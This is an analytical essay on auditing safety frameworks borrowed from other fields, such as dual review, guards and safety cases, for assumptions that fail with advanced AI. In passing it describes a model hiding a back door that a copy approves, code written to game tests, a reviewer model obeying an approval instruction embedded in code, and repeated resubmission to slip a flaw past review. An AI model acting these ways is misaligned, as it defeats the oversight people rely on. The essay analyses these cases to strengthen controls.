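# Auditing a borrowed framework for assumptions that fail under advanced AI

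## What it means to borrow a framework for advanced AI

Researchers in advanced AI safety take many of their methods from older fields. Safety engineers, security specialists and economists have spent decades learning how to manage reactors, computer networks and employees, and some of what they learned seems to fit AI systems that write software or handle money. But they developed each method for a particular kind of thing, and what is true of that thing may not be true of an AI system.

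A company might require that when one employee proposes a risky change, such as one to the software that moves customers' money, a second employee approves it before it takes effect. If the company then gives both jobs to copies of one AI model, the written rule stays the same and every change still carries two signatures. This arrangement is plausible. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) describes how software teams rely on a second engineer to decide whether to ship, edit or reject a change, and how AI workflows have begun to imitate this by having one model draft and another inspect.

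Among employees, the two-signature rule works because two people seldom overlook the same flaw or share a wish to steal. Nobody needed to write that reason down. Suppose each reviewer misses one flaw in ten. If their misses are independent, both will miss about one flaw in a hundred. If their misses correlate, the chance that both miss a flaw is p² + ρp(1 − p), where p is each reviewer's miss rate and ρ is the correlation between their misses. At ρ = 0.4, both miss about 4.6 flaws in a hundred, and at ρ = 1, the second reviewer catches nothing the first missed.

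Measurements on a related task suggest that the correlation between errors made by copies of a model is well above zero. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) studied language models that judge which of two answers is better. Two judges trained from the same model, differing only in the random seed of their training, had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Using a reviewer from another AI company may help less than one would hope. Three leading judges from different providers, each right more than 90% of the time, made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independence predicts. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports higher correlation among more accurate models, and among models that share a developer or a base architecture. Judging answers differs from reviewing code,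 so these figures don't carry over directly, but they are reason enough not to estimate the chance that two reviewers both miss a flaw by squaring the miss rate of one.

Copies of a model share dispositions as well as blind spots. If one employee in a hundred is dishonest, two employees picked at random will both be dishonest about once in ten thousand times. But if one copy of a model would hide a back door in code, another copy reviewing that code may well approve it. Engineers call this common-cause failure, where several safeguards fail together for one shared reason.

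The two-signature rule is a small example of a *borrowed framework*, a set of concepts, methods and results that people developed in one field and others apply to AI. The *source field* is where people developed and tested the framework, here the internal controls of firms. The *controlled system* is whatever the framework's users want to keep safe or direct, such as a reactor, an employee, a program or an AI system. At the company, the controlled system changed from staff to model copies, and one of those copies is now also part of the control.

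### Frameworks, metaphors and analogies

A framework lets us draw inferences that a metaphor only suggests. Calling an AI model "the new intern" encourages listeners to expect eagerness and mistakes, but it provides no way to derive a conclusion that could turn out false. The two-signature rule does, because it derives a joint miss rate from two separate ones. Bartha (2015), in *Analogy in the natural sciences*, similarly distinguishes an analogy, which typically lists similarities explicitly, from a metaphor such as "heat is a fluid", which conveys them in an open-ended way. The distinction blurs in practice. *AI is Like…*, the Institute for Law & AI's review of 55 analogies for AI, describes "foundational metaphors" so embedded in policy programmes that people may no longer recognise them as metaphors.

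The most useful tool for laying out a comparison comes from Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science who wrote on the subject in the 1960s. She sorted the features of the source and the target into three groups. The *positive analogy* contains the features both are known to have, the *negative analogy* contains the known differences, and the *neutral analogy* contains the features of the source that the target may or may not have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* illustrates this with billiard balls as a model of a gas. Balls and molecules both have mass, but only balls have colours. The model also leads us to ask whether the two have the same cross-section in collisions, which we cannot learn from the model itself.

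For the two signatures, the positive analogy includes a model copy's ability to read a change and refuse it, as an employee can. The negative analogy includes the copies' shared parameters and lack of a salary. How often the reviewing copy misses what the writing copy missed started out as neutral, but results like those of Hossain and colleagues push it towards the negative side. Ideally, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every neutral item ends up on one side or the other. It gives the example of Niels Bohr's model of the atom, which worked for hydrogen but whose neutral items proved negative once physicists applied it to atoms with more than one electron. A framework that suits today's AI systems could fail on their successors in the same way.

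Sorting or counting features does not show which of them matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein, in which "has the same colour as" among swans behaves logically just like "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of one colour gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect congruent lines to do so. Hesse required a causal link between the shared features and the predicted one, and rejected an analogy if an essential property of the source was missing from the target. The analogy between heat and a fluid failed this second test when physicists discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved. But which properties are essential depends on the argument. Rectangles and boxes differ in many essential ways, and one can still reason well from one to the other.

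Bartha therefore starts inside the source field. He asks for a clear connection there between the known similarities and the feature one wants to carry over (*prior association*). He also asks that no known critical difference would stop the same kind of connection from holding in the target (*potential for generalization*). For example, the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter, so one might infer by analogy that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. To assess this inference, Bartha would write out the proof for rectangles, list its concepts and assumptions, and check whether any of them lacks a counterpart in three dimensions. The connection need not be causal. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory and inferred that pointed rods would attract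 lightning too. He knew of a strong correlation but no mechanism, and he called for an experiment.

An *audit* of a borrowed framework applies these two ideas. The auditor examines the connection that made the framework work in its source field, identifies the features of the controlled system that the connection depends on, and asks whether each is positive, negative or neutral for AI. Overall resemblance is irrelevant. For example, the copies' lack of a salary doesn't affect the argument from independent errors, which doesn't depend on pay, but it seriously weakens any argument that a reviewer will be careful for fear of losing the job.

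### Three properties that strain borrowed frameworks

An *adversarial system* chooses its actions partly for their effect on the controls that people place on it. A *capability gap* is the controlled system's advantage over its controllers in finding, judging or carrying out actions in some domain. A *self-modifying system* changes its later behaviour by altering its memory, tools, code, training or successors.

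A thermostat switches the heating on, the room warms, and an hour later the thermostat switches the heating off. Its action changed the temperature reading, and so what it did next, but the rule that turns readings into switching stayed the same. To exclude this from self-modification, "later behaviour" has to mean what the system would do if it faced the same situation again. By that definition, a plain thermostat is not self-modifying, but one that records when the household is out and rewrites its own schedule is, in a small way. Neither is adversarial, because although a thermostat counteracts an open window, the window is not a control on the thermostat, and when the owner turns the dial, the thermostat follows the new setting.

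A chess engine is far more capable than its owner, but only at chess. "More capable than humans" is therefore too vague for an audit unless the domain and the controllers are specified. The engine picks every move to beat its opponent, but it isn't adversarial toward its controller, because it picks no move to affect the controls on it, which are the rules, the clock and the off switch. It adapts to the clock when it divides up its thinking time, without acting on the clock itself.

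The hardest case is a model that games a score. Developers reward a model when its code passes a set of tests, and the model learns to write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. The model is adversarial under the definition, even though it has no plan to deceive anyone, because the tests are a control and training favoured this code for passing them without doing the task. The definition does not require the model to reason about the tests. An "effect on the controls" must be narrower than a high score, since a student who learns the material also gets a better mark. The action must make a control detect less, block less or measure wrongly. An ordinary bug that the tests happen to miss does not count, because the model did not write it because the tests would miss it. This wider sense of "adversarial" suits an audit better than the one some people prefer,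 which covers only systems with intentions. With or without intentions, failures collect where the controls are weak, and statistics about random failure stop applying.

Each property can occur alone. The chess engine has only the gap if it learns nothing between games. The score-gaming model has only the adversarial property if its developers have frozen it and could easily do the task better themselves. An office assistant has only the self-modifying property if it keeps notes for its later sessions, works no better than the clerk who supervises it, and doesn't choose actions for their effect on the clerk's checks. An assumption may hold under two of the properties and fail under the third, so an auditor has to test it against each one separately.

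### What the source fields take for granted

Safety engineers make the most methodical arguments that a system will very rarely fail. They often present such an argument as a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The engineers generally assume that people designed the system out of parts, that accidents happen when parts fail or interact in unforeseen ways, and that the parts do not work around the safeguards.

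Computer security specialists assume an opponent from the outset, but they also assume that defenders understand the system piece by piece. In SQL injection, a classic attack, a program pastes a user's text into a database command, and the database runs some of that text as an instruction. Each piece does what its designers intended, and the vulnerability comes from how the two interact. A large AI model gives defenders few pieces they can usefully reason about and little understanding of each. It has billions of parameters, far more than the number of parts in any bank's software, but analysts who assess the risk from a model seldom get anywhere by reasoning about single parameters. Security also lacks a common method for showing that a system is secure enough, beyond checklists and hiring people to attack it.

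Economists start from agents who have preferences and respond to incentives. They often add idealizations, the philosophers' term for deliberate distortions that make a problem tractable. Standard examples are omniscient, fully rational agents and markets in perfect equilibrium. Principal-agent theory, which studies how one party gets another to act on its behalf, drops the assumption of omniscience. An employee knows things that the employer cannot observe, and may therefore collect an *agency rent*, a gain beyond the minimum needed to make the employee take the job. The basic theory still assumes that the agent's preferences stay fixed and that the employer can offer or withhold something the agent wants. Whether a borrower can relax such assumptions one at a time depends on the model. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on models cites work by Robert Batterman and Collin Rice on distortions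 that nobody can remove without dismantling the whole model.

Game theory connects economics and security. Los Angeles airport reportedly randomised its security deployments to limit the harm a terrorist could do by choosing the best response to them. That calculation requires a reasonably accurate description of what the attacker can do. When an AI system is much more capable than its controllers, they are badly placed to write one.

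### The dispute over analogies

Some people in the AI debate want to stop using analogies altogether and argue from direct evidence and explicit models instead. Speakers have compared AI to an alien species, an engineered virus and a chimpanzee that grows up in a human home. Critics reply that a speaker could just as easily have chosen a golden retriever, which would suggest the opposite conclusion. Listeners come away believing that they have a model of AI when they have only a picture. Such pictures can also change opinions. In an experiment that the Institute for Law & AI cites, people who read about crime as a "beast" favoured law-and-order policies more than people who read about it as a "virus", although a majority in both groups favoured those policies.

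The defenders' best reply is that the systems in question do not exist yet, so nobody can study them directly. A forecast that extrapolates from current models is also an analogy, with assumptions that are harder to see. Defenders add that an analogy can suggest a hypothesis worth testing even if it cannot settle whether the hypothesis is true. Philosophers disagree about how much support an analogy can give. Hesse thought that some analogies could confirm a hypothesis. Bartha holds that they can only make it plausible enough to deserve a non-negligible starting probability, because the similarities were already common knowledge. John Norton, another philosopher of science, denies that any general rule of analogy exists and argues that each inference rests on facts specific to the target.

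The critics are largely right about metaphors. Their objection is much weaker against a framework whose connection someone has written out, because others can then check it step by step. *analogy bank for ai safety* gives the basic form of the argument: B leads to C, A is sufficiently similar to B in the relevant ways, so A leads to C. Nearly all the disagreement is about which similarities are relevant, and Bartha's procedure is a way to settle that for one conclusion at a time. Anyone who dismisses a precedent because "AI is different" should also name the feature that fails and the conclusion that depended on it, since one can always imagine a system powerful enough to break any comparison.

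An unexamined framework can misdirect research. Nineteenth-century physicists who thought of atoms as resonating like tuning forks spent years searching spectral lines for the frequency patterns of a harmonic oscillator, but quantum theory later explained the lines in an entirely different way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a worse possibility, in which researchers keep producing data to fit a misleading analogy and so entrench it.

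### The steps of an audit

1. State the framework, the conclusion its users want from it, and the connection that supports that conclusion in the source field.
2. List what the framework takes for granted about the controlled system.
3. Find the *load-bearing assumptions*, those whose failure would change or remove a wanted conclusion. The *negation test* does this: suppose an assumption false and check which conclusions still follow.
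4. Test each load-bearing assumption against a system that is adversarial, then one with a capability gap, then one that modifies itself.
5. Decide whether to *repair* the framework (replace the failed assumption), *restrict* it (keep it only where the assumption holds) or *abandon* it (stop drawing conclusions from it). For assumptions that still hold, name *signposts*: events or thresholds, fixed in advance, that show an assumption is becoming vulnerable.

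## Finding a framework's unstated assumptions

Nobody had written down why the two-signature rule worked, and textbooks on larger frameworks leave similar gaps. An auditor can't ask whether an assumption holds for AI until someone has noticed it.

### From choices back to assumptions

The best-developed method comes from military planning. In the late 1980s the US Army was trying to work out how it would fight up to 30 years later, and its planners had relied on extrapolating current trends. Researchers at RAND, a non-profit research institute, thought trends were a poor guide in uncertain times, so they developed a method that starts from an existing plan and looks for the assumptions underneath it. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes five steps. The first two identify the plan's important assumptions and find which of them could fail. The other three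 set signposts to watch for and choose actions that protect an assumption or prepare for its failure.

They define an assumption as "an assertion about some characteristic of the future" on which an organisation's current operations or plans rest. The definition deliberately leaves open whether the assertion is true. "The Iraqi army has 3,304 tanks" looks like a fact, but somebody arrived at the number by indirect measurement, and planners who treat it as a fact won't ask what happens if it is wrong. An auditor can apply the same definition to assertions about the controlled system instead of the future. "The second reviewer is not the author" is then an assumption of the two-signature rule, even at a company where it is obviously true.

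Planners state some assumptions explicitly, either because a superior told them to (for example, that NATO will still exist in 15 years) or because they chose to (for example, that there will be no major nuclear war). Implicit assumptions may be *unrecognised*, because nobody has thought of them, or *suppressed*, because people know about them but would rather not discuss them. The Army's draft doctrine contained both kinds. Its writers had not recognised that they were counting on at least matching any enemy in long-range weapons, and they had suppressed the assumption that a separate Army would still exist 15 years later. AI developers may also have suppressed assumptions. A company's safety policy might work only if its managers would actually withdraw a profitable model, and the staff who wrote the policy may doubt this without saying so in writing.

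To find implicit assumptions, Dewar and colleagues look for statements in the plan that express a choice, and ask what would have to be true for that choice to be right. "We will stress offensive operations" is a good place to start, because an army could sensibly have stressed defence instead. "We will produce the highest quality soldiers" is a poor one, because hardly any army would choose otherwise. The two-signature rule also contains a choice. For the same money, the company could have given the first employee twice as long to check the change, or bought more automated testing. Adding a second person is the better choice only if that person tends to catch what the first would miss on a second look. The rule therefore assumes that the two people's errors are independent, and finding this assumption requires no knowledge of AI.

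An implicit assumption is hard to prove, because the planners may deny making it. The RAND researchers argued from the weight of evidence. They considered where the plan relied on the assumption, how the plan would suffer if it were false, and whether the planners had said what to do in that case. If the planners had said nothing, they had probably taken the assumption for granted. The researchers also interviewed the drafters, and they recommend reading speeches, testimony and the studies that preceded a plan.

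Their main case was a draft doctrine from September 1990 called AirLand Battle-Future. After reading the documents, they agreed with the drafters on a list of 23 assumptions, 15 explicit and 8 implicit. They published nine as examples and judged that only the implicit ones among them were arguably important. They called an assumption important if the Army would have to change its plans significantly were it false, which is the idea behind the negation test. The assumption that the Army would fight alongside foreign forces was not important in this sense, because the Army could fight alone without changing its operations, even though it had spent a great deal preparing to fight with others. The assumption that its long-range weapons would be effective was important, because the doctrine would have serious problems if they were not.

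Nine examples are too few to show that written assumptions are usually harmless, but the pattern makes sense because a planner who writes an assumption down has at least had the chance to prepare for its failure.

In the second step, planners identify which important assumptions could fail within a set period. They limit the period because almost anything can fail eventually. They consider events that are plausible in that period, not just the most likely one, and look for several ways each assumption could fail. For example, the Army once assumed it would keep large forces in Europe. That assumption could have failed if an enemy had overrun Europe, its governments had asked the Americans to leave, or voters at home had forced a withdrawal. Instead, the threat disappeared, and Dewar and colleagues concede that planners would not have picked this as the most plausible change.

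To get beyond extrapolation, the researchers asked 16 experts to imagine waking up after sleeping for 30 years. Each expert could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world before guessing the Army's new role and methods. The experts saw one another's questions and revised their own over three rounds, and 14 of them completed all three. The questions showed what the experts thought might have changed, and the researchers then matched these changes to the assumptions they would break. The researchers had no systematic way to do this matching and called it a creative process.

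An auditor can run the same exercise for AI. The manager in charge of the two-signature rule could imagine returning after five years to find that AI systems write and review every change, then list ten questions to ask before keeping the rule. Did one company train both systems? Can the writer see the reviewer's past decisions? Each question points to something the rule depended on. Insiders are essential for the first step because they know the plan, but Dewar and colleagues thought it almost better to ask people from outside the organisation to do the second.

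### The key assumptions check

Intelligence analysts use a simpler technique, the *key assumptions check*, which they apply to a conclusion rather than a plan. Artner, Girven and Bruce (2016), in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, describe it as a systematic effort to make explicit, and then question, the assumptions behind an analyst's reasoning. They reviewed one CIA assessment that relied largely on such a check. The analysts behind it identified four assumptions supporting a widely shared judgement. For each assumption, they weighed the evidence for and against it, noted what information was missing, and worked out what would follow if it was wrong. They also looked for signs that it had once been correct but no longer was. This last step suits borrowed frameworks particularly well, because many of their assumptions were true in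 the source field.

The check also breaks a compound belief into parts. *Key Assumptions Check*, an online summary of the technique, gives the example of the sniper who attacked people around Washington, DC in 2002. The prevailing theory was that he was a lone white man with military training who drove a white van. These five claims deserved different amounts of confidence. It was highly likely that the sniper was male, but military training was only a possibility. A credible witness had reported a white van, but more than 70,000 white vans were registered in the suburbs. The sniper was actually a Black man with an accomplice and a blue Chevrolet Caprice. If five independent claims each have an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only about a third.

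"The reviewer is independent" is a compound belief of the same sort. It could mean that the reviewer did not write the change, gains nothing from approving it, was trained separately from the author, has not heard the author's reasoning, or can refuse approval without being overruled. A second copy of the model that wrote the change may well not have seen the author's reasoning, but it certainly had the same training.

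### Walking through an engineering process

Safety engineers follow a written process, which an auditor can search for assumptions one step at a time. Bloomfield and Rushby, who have worked on critical systems for decades, summarise the process in eight steps in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025). At each step, the auditor asks what has to be true of the controlled system for the step to work. The first column of the table follows their summary, and the second gives an auditor's answers.

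| Step | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| 1. Environment: describe the system's surroundings, including sensors, weather and people | People know the surroundings in advance, and the system does not reshape them |
| 2. System requirements: state what effects the system should have on its surroundings | Someone can state the wanted effects, and the system pursues no others |
| 3. Hazard analysis: find the circumstances that could lead to harm | People can foresee those circumstances, and nothing seeks out the ones they missed |
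| 4. Safety requirements: set constraints, acceptable failure rates and layers of defence | Failures have stable rates, and one fault does not defeat several layers |
| 5. Requirements validation: check that the safety requirements deal with every hazard, and repeat as fixes create new ones | The repetition settles down |
| 6. System specification: describe how the system will work | The system works in a way that people can describe |
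| 7. Implementation and verification: build the system and show that it meets the specification and safety requirements | The system behaves in use as it does under examination |
| 8. Assurance case: argue that all this work supports the claim of safety | The system in service is still the one that people examined |

Several of these answers would be odd things to say about an autopilot. Nobody at an aircraft manufacturer worries that the altitude controller behaves better during tests. So besides reading the process, the auditor has to ask at each step what engineers in the source field have never needed to worry about.

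Bloomfield and Rushby find steps 6 and 7 hard for AI components in general. Developers train these components instead of designing them in detail, so they lack firm knowledge of how one works in any particular instance, which makes its workings difficult to specify or verify. They also find steps 1 to 5 hard for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other companies build products on. The developer of such a model doesn't know whether a customer will use it to summarise emails or to approve payments, and so cannot describe the environment or list the hazards. The companies that build the products have to do this work. What the model's developer could usefully promise them about the model in general is an open question.

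Aviation's record suggests that the early steps deserve much of an auditor's time. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification (step 7). They trace all the failures to requirements validation (step 5), sometimes because of mistakes in steps 1 to 4. They presumably mean accidents caused by the aircraft's systems. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose MCAS software pushed the nose down when a single sensor indicated that it was too high. The manufacturer had not dealt with the likelihood and danger of a fault in that sensor. Two aircraft crashed, although the software had done what its specification required.

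Engineers verify aircraft software mostly by reading the code, running automated checks on it and testing it. These methods are slow and expensive, but the industry knows how to carry them out. Verification compares one thing engineers wrote with another, whereas validation compares what they wrote with everything that could happen to an aircraft, which nobody has fully described. Bloomfield and Rushby say that writing and validating good safety requirements is extremely difficult, and that hazard analysis is harder still.

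This record doesn't transfer easily to AI. Verification got its reputation from software that engineers could read line by line. A borrower may also leave out the steps where failures have clustered. Bloomfield and Rushby make this complaint about "Guaranteed Safe" AI, a family of proposals for giving quantitative guarantees about an AI system's behaviour using a world model, a formal safety specification and a verifier. They count these proposals as covering steps 1, 4 and 7, and leaving hazard analysis, requirements validation and the assurance case implicit at best. A borrower who leaves out a step assumes that its work has already been done, in this case that someone has already found the hazards.

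Safeguards bring in assumptions too. Engineers often surround a part they don't fully understand with a *guard*, a simple monitor that steps in when a few outside readings leave a safe range. They can guard a reactor by measuring temperature, pressure, flow and nuclear activity, without modelling the core in detail. This works because the readings track the danger and nothing in the core adjusts them to hide it.

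### Theorems and practitioners

If a framework includes a theorem or a formal model, some of its assumptions are already listed as hypotheses. Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, is a natural one to borrow for a panel of AI reviewers. It assumes that a question has two possible answers, that an odd number of voters answer independently, and that each is right with the same probability p. If p is above one half, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and that probability approaches certainty as the panel grows. With three voters, the majority is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is 97.2% when p is 90%. But when p is 40%, as it might be for a flaw that someone has taken care to hide, the majority is right only 35.2% of the time, and adding voters lowers that further.

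Condorcet's jury theorem states some of its assumptions as hypotheses, which an auditor can copy straight into the list. There are two possible answers, voters decide independently, and each voter has the same probability p, above one half, of being right. If any of these is false, the proof no longer applies, though the result may still hold. Because p is a constant, the theorem also assumes that a voter's accuracy doesn't depend on who is watching or how the last vote went. An auditor can find assumptions like this by reading a model's definitions as carefully as its hypotheses.

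Other assumptions appear in no theorem and are found only in what practitioners habitually do. Bank staff could tell someone borrowing the two-signature rule that banks combine it with other controls. Many banks also make employees take two consecutive weeks of leave, so that a colleague handles their accounts and has a chance to discover a concealed fraud. This may be part of the reason the two-signature rule has a good record, but the text of the rule doesn't mention it. *Why Tradecraft Will Not Save Intelligence Analysis*, in War on the Rocks, points out that a generic method such as the key assumptions check doesn't teach an analyst how a foreign political system works or what a report from inside it means. Such a method doesn't teach an auditor about banks or reactors either, which is a good reason to consult people in the source field, as some AI researchers have consulted contract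 theorists.

But practitioners can miss assumptions too. In a 2002 book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar observes that assumptions an organisation once stated can become so embedded in its standard procedures that everyone accepts them and nobody can challenge them. It is therefore better to ask practitioners when the method last failed them, and in which cases they would refuse to use it, than to ask what they assume.

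### Questions about the controlled system

The same kinds of assumptions recur across frameworks, so an auditor can reuse a list of questions. The auditor answers each question twice, once for the system the framework originally dealt with and once for the AI system. Where the answers differ, an assumption may fail.

1. What does it seek, if anything? Does it want something that its controllers can give or withhold, and does it gain when a control fails?
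2. What does it know? In particular, does it know how the controls work and when someone is watching?
3. What can it do, how fast and how often? Would its controllers recognise a bad action if they saw one?
4. Do its copies, parts or colleagues fail independently?
5. Does it change, and would anybody notice?
6. Who can sanction it, and would the sanction make a difference to its behaviour?
7. Are its reports truthful, including those about itself?
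8. When it fails, do people survive the failure, notice it and get the chance to correct it?

For the two-signature rule, the fourth question points to the correlated errors that Hossain and colleagues measured, and the sixth shows that the reviewer has no job to lose. The remaining questions reveal assumptions that are easier to miss.

The first question is what the reviewer is trying to do. A language model asked to judge a proposed change may also follow instructions written in the change. If the code includes a comment instructing reviewers to approve it, an employee will become suspicious, but a model might comply.

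An employee has only a rough idea of what a colleague will overlook. If a copy of a model will review its code, the model can find out what the copy will overlook by reviewing the draft itself before submitting it. An honest model would use this to remove flaws, but the copy will probably miss any that remain. The copy's approval therefore adds less assurance than its general record of catching flaws would suggest.

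The third question shows how much the rule depends on the limits of what an employee can do. After a colleague rejects a change, an employee will hesitate to resubmit it 20 times with small alterations. Suppose that a reviewer catches a given flaw 95% of the time, and that its misses are independent across attempts. A writer that submits 20 versions with that flaw then has a 64% chance of getting one through. Independence helps the writer here because each version is a new chance for the reviewer to miss the flaw. The company never wrote down that a rejection is final, because its employees already treated it as final.

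Volume matters even if the writer gives up after one rejection. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.4, about 4.6% of flawed changes got past both reviewers. That is about five a year if staff produce 100 flawed changes a year, and about 460 if a faster system produces 10,000. The people who clean up afterwards may be able to handle five a year but not 460.

The framework may also assume that a team changes gradually. Employees tend to join and leave one at a time, so the team's past record remains a fair guide to its reviewing. But when a developer releases a new version of a model, the company may replace both the writer and the reviewer on the same afternoon, and the record then describes models the company no longer uses.

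Reviewers depend on truthful reports because they seldom read everything and often rely on the author's summary of what a change does. Among colleagues, false summaries are serious and fairly rare. When a model writes the change, the company would have to measure how often the summary matches the code.

Finally, the rule always lets a few bad changes through. The company can tolerate this because it can usually reverse a payment or restore the previous version of the software. It can still do so when models write and review the changes, as long as somebody notices in time. But it can't rely on this if a change disables the backups or the alarms, whether a person or a model wrote it. The assumption that bad changes can be caught and undone was already shaky before AI, and audits will often find a few others that were too.

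### Whether these techniques improve judgement

Nobody has good evidence that listing assumptions leads to better conclusions. After the intelligence failures over the September 11 attacks and Iraq, a 2004 US law mandated structured techniques, which include the key assumptions check. Ten years later, Artner and colleagues interviewed managers and analysts and found that none of their agencies routinely measured whether the techniques improved analysis. They also found little or no evidence on whether any particular technique corrects the errors it targets.

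Artner and colleagues then read 63 intelligence papers as a pilot study. Eighteen visibly used a structured technique, and these generally considered a wider range of outcomes than the rest. The few papers with an explicit assumptions check separated assumptions from judgements particularly clearly. These results are only modestly encouraging, because nobody assigned the techniques at random and better analysts may have used them more. A clearly labelled assumption can also still lead to a wrong conclusion. Artner and colleagues did not mean the results to apply to intelligence papers in general.

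The experiments they cite had mixed results. Of two experiments from 2000, one found that structured hypothesis testing markedly improved analysts' accuracy, and the other found little effect. Other studies found that using a devil's advocate, a person whose job is to argue against the favoured view, sometimes made people more confident in that view. Similarly, an auditor could become more confident in a framework just because they had drawn up a long list of its assumptions.

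*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) reports a randomised experiment on a related technique, in which analysts score each piece of evidence against each competing hypothesis. The researchers gave 50 British intelligence analysts a fictional case with 12 clues and asked for the probability that a detained person belonged to each of four tribes. Analysts who had learned and used the technique were better at telling which clues were useful, but their probabilities were slightly less accurate than the others'. Accuracy improved much more when the researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to obey the rules of probability and then combined them across analysts, which cut the average error by 61%. The task supplied all the relevant probabilities, leaving little for an assumptions check to uncover, so the result bears more on weighing evidence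 than on finding premises. It still shows that a technique can look sensible, and even help with one part of a task, without improving the final answer.

The other evidence is testimony from the people who developed the methods. Dewar reports that a typical application turns up at least one or two implicit assumptions that matter, often to the planners' amazement. One manufacturer's plans appeared to depend on an endless economic boom. RAND pointed this out in late 2000, and the market turned while the company was still considering it. Dewar admits that it is difficult to count the surprises a method has prevented.

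An auditor can use an assumption that a technique turns up without trusting the technique. Once someone has written "a rejection is final", others can check whether it holds for the AI system. The weakness of the evidence for the technique matters much more when someone claims to have found every assumption. Dewar and colleagues say that planners cannot know when they have them all, and expect the list to grow each time an organisation repeats the exercise. They would rather planners spent their effort on the most important assumptions already found than on hunting for missing ones. That is reasonable for an army that revises its plans every few years, but less reassuring when nobody might be able to correct the first failure.

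Dewar's book, which replaced the word "important" with "load-bearing", recommends showing the list of assumptions to outsiders under the caption "These are all the load-bearing assumptions we could think of." The caption invites readers to add assumptions that seem too obvious to mention, and Dewar reports that some of the most critical assumptions were found this way.

Two auditors who work separately can estimate how many assumptions they have both missed. Suppose one finds 15, the other finds 12, and 9 appear on both lists. The second auditor has found 9 of the first auditor's 15, or 60%. If the second auditor also found 60% of all the assumptions, there are 20 in total. The two lists together contain 18, so about two are still missing. Biologists estimate animal populations in this way, and software engineers have used it to estimate undiscovered bugs. But the calculation requires the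 auditors' misses to be independent. Two people who learned a framework from the same textbook will tend to overlook the same things, so their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. Getting the second list from a copy of the AI model that wrote the first would probably make the underestimate worse.

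## Which false assumptions matter

A framework can have 20 assumptions, most of them false if taken literally. For example, no two reviewers make perfectly independent errors, and no employee misses exactly one flaw in ten every day. If one false assumption were enough to reject a framework, no framework would be usable even in its own field. The auditor therefore has to find the few assumptions that the desired conclusion depends on.

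### The negation test

1. Write down the wanted conclusion, precisely enough that it could turn out to be false.
2. List the premises that the argument for it uses.
3. Suppose one premise is false, in a way that could plausibly happen with the AI system, and keep the others.
4. Record whether the conclusion stands, weakens, reverses or becomes undetermined. Then restore that premise and negate the next.

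The earlier claim was that two reviewers who each miss one flaw in ten will both miss about one in a hundred. That claim *stands* if the reviewers are unpaid, because the calculation doesn't use their pay. It *weakens* if they tend to miss the same flaws, because the second reviewer then catches fewer of those the first missed. It becomes *undetermined* if the author of the code picks flaws that reviewers tend to overlook, because the one-in-ten figure came from ordinary flaws. A conclusion *reverses* when its opposite follows. For example, if each member of Condorcet's panel is right less than half the time, adding members makes the panel less accurate.

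Mathematicians prove that an axiom is independent of the others by finding a structure in which that axiom is false and the rest are true. *Controversies on the Empirical Significance of Auxiliary Assumptions* (Caamaño Alegre, 2020) describes how the philosopher Karl Popper adapted this method to science. When a prediction fails, the experiment doesn't show which of the many assumptions behind it was wrong. Popper suggested keeping the supporting assumptions, replacing the main hypothesis, and checking whether the new combination fits the observation that refuted the old one. If it does, the supporting assumptions probably did not cause the failure. An auditor has to do this kind of work before any prediction has failed.

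A premise can be false in several ways, with different results. Independence fails if two reviewers overlook the same flaws, but it also fails if they have complementary specialisms, in which case fewer than one flaw in a hundred will get past both. The auditor has to say which failure the AI system would produce and roughly how large it would be.

An auditor can also easily record "undetermined" too often. A proof fails if it relies on a false premise, but its conclusion may have other support. The auditor should look for that support before recording "undetermined."

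An auditor who negates one premise at a time can miss premises that compensate for each other. Suppose a company relies on code review to stop bad changes and on backups to undo any that get through. Neither safeguard looks essential when tested alone, because the other still limits the damage. The auditor should also negate such premises together, especially when a single event could defeat both, such as a reviewer approving a change that disables the backups.

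Philosophers who study models often recommend a related check, robustness analysis, as a plausible way to deal with unrealistic assumptions (Fuller 2025). The researcher tries to derive the same conclusion from several models that contain different false assumptions, rather than removing a premise. If every model yields the conclusion, it probably doesn't depend on any one of those assumptions. It could still depend on a false assumption that all the models share, and models from a single source field are likely to share several.

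### Friedman's case for ignoring assumptions

The economist Milton Friedman made the best-known argument against this kind of audit. In *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), he argued that we should judge a theory by whether it predicts accurately enough for our purpose, not by whether its assumptions are realistic. He thought important theories would have wildly unrealistic assumptions, because a theory is important when it explains a lot with a little. In a passage that Caamaño Alegre quotes, he says a fully realistic theory of the wheat market would have to include the colour of every trader's hair and eyes, which would make it unusable.

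Friedman's main example is the formula for a falling body, s = ½gt², where s is the distance fallen, t is the time and g is about 32 feet per second per second. Physicists derive it for a vacuum. The air pressure at sea level is about 15 pounds per square inch, and he asked whether 15 is close enough to zero. The answer depends on what is falling. The formula is very nearly right for a compact ball dropped from a roof, but wildly wrong for a feather. It is also noticeably less accurate for a ball dropped from an aeroplane at 30,000 feet, although the air there is much thinner, because the ball falls far enough to reach a top speed. Anyone who judged the formula by how nearly true its assumption was would mistakenly trust it more at 30,000 feet than at the roof.

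Another example is the hypothesis that a tree's leaves grow as if each were trying to get as much sunlight as it could. Leaves don't try to do anything, but the hypothesis correctly predicts where they will be densest. Someone borrowing a framework for AI could similarly argue that it may not matter whether a model really has preferences, as long as it behaves as if it had the ones the framework assumes.

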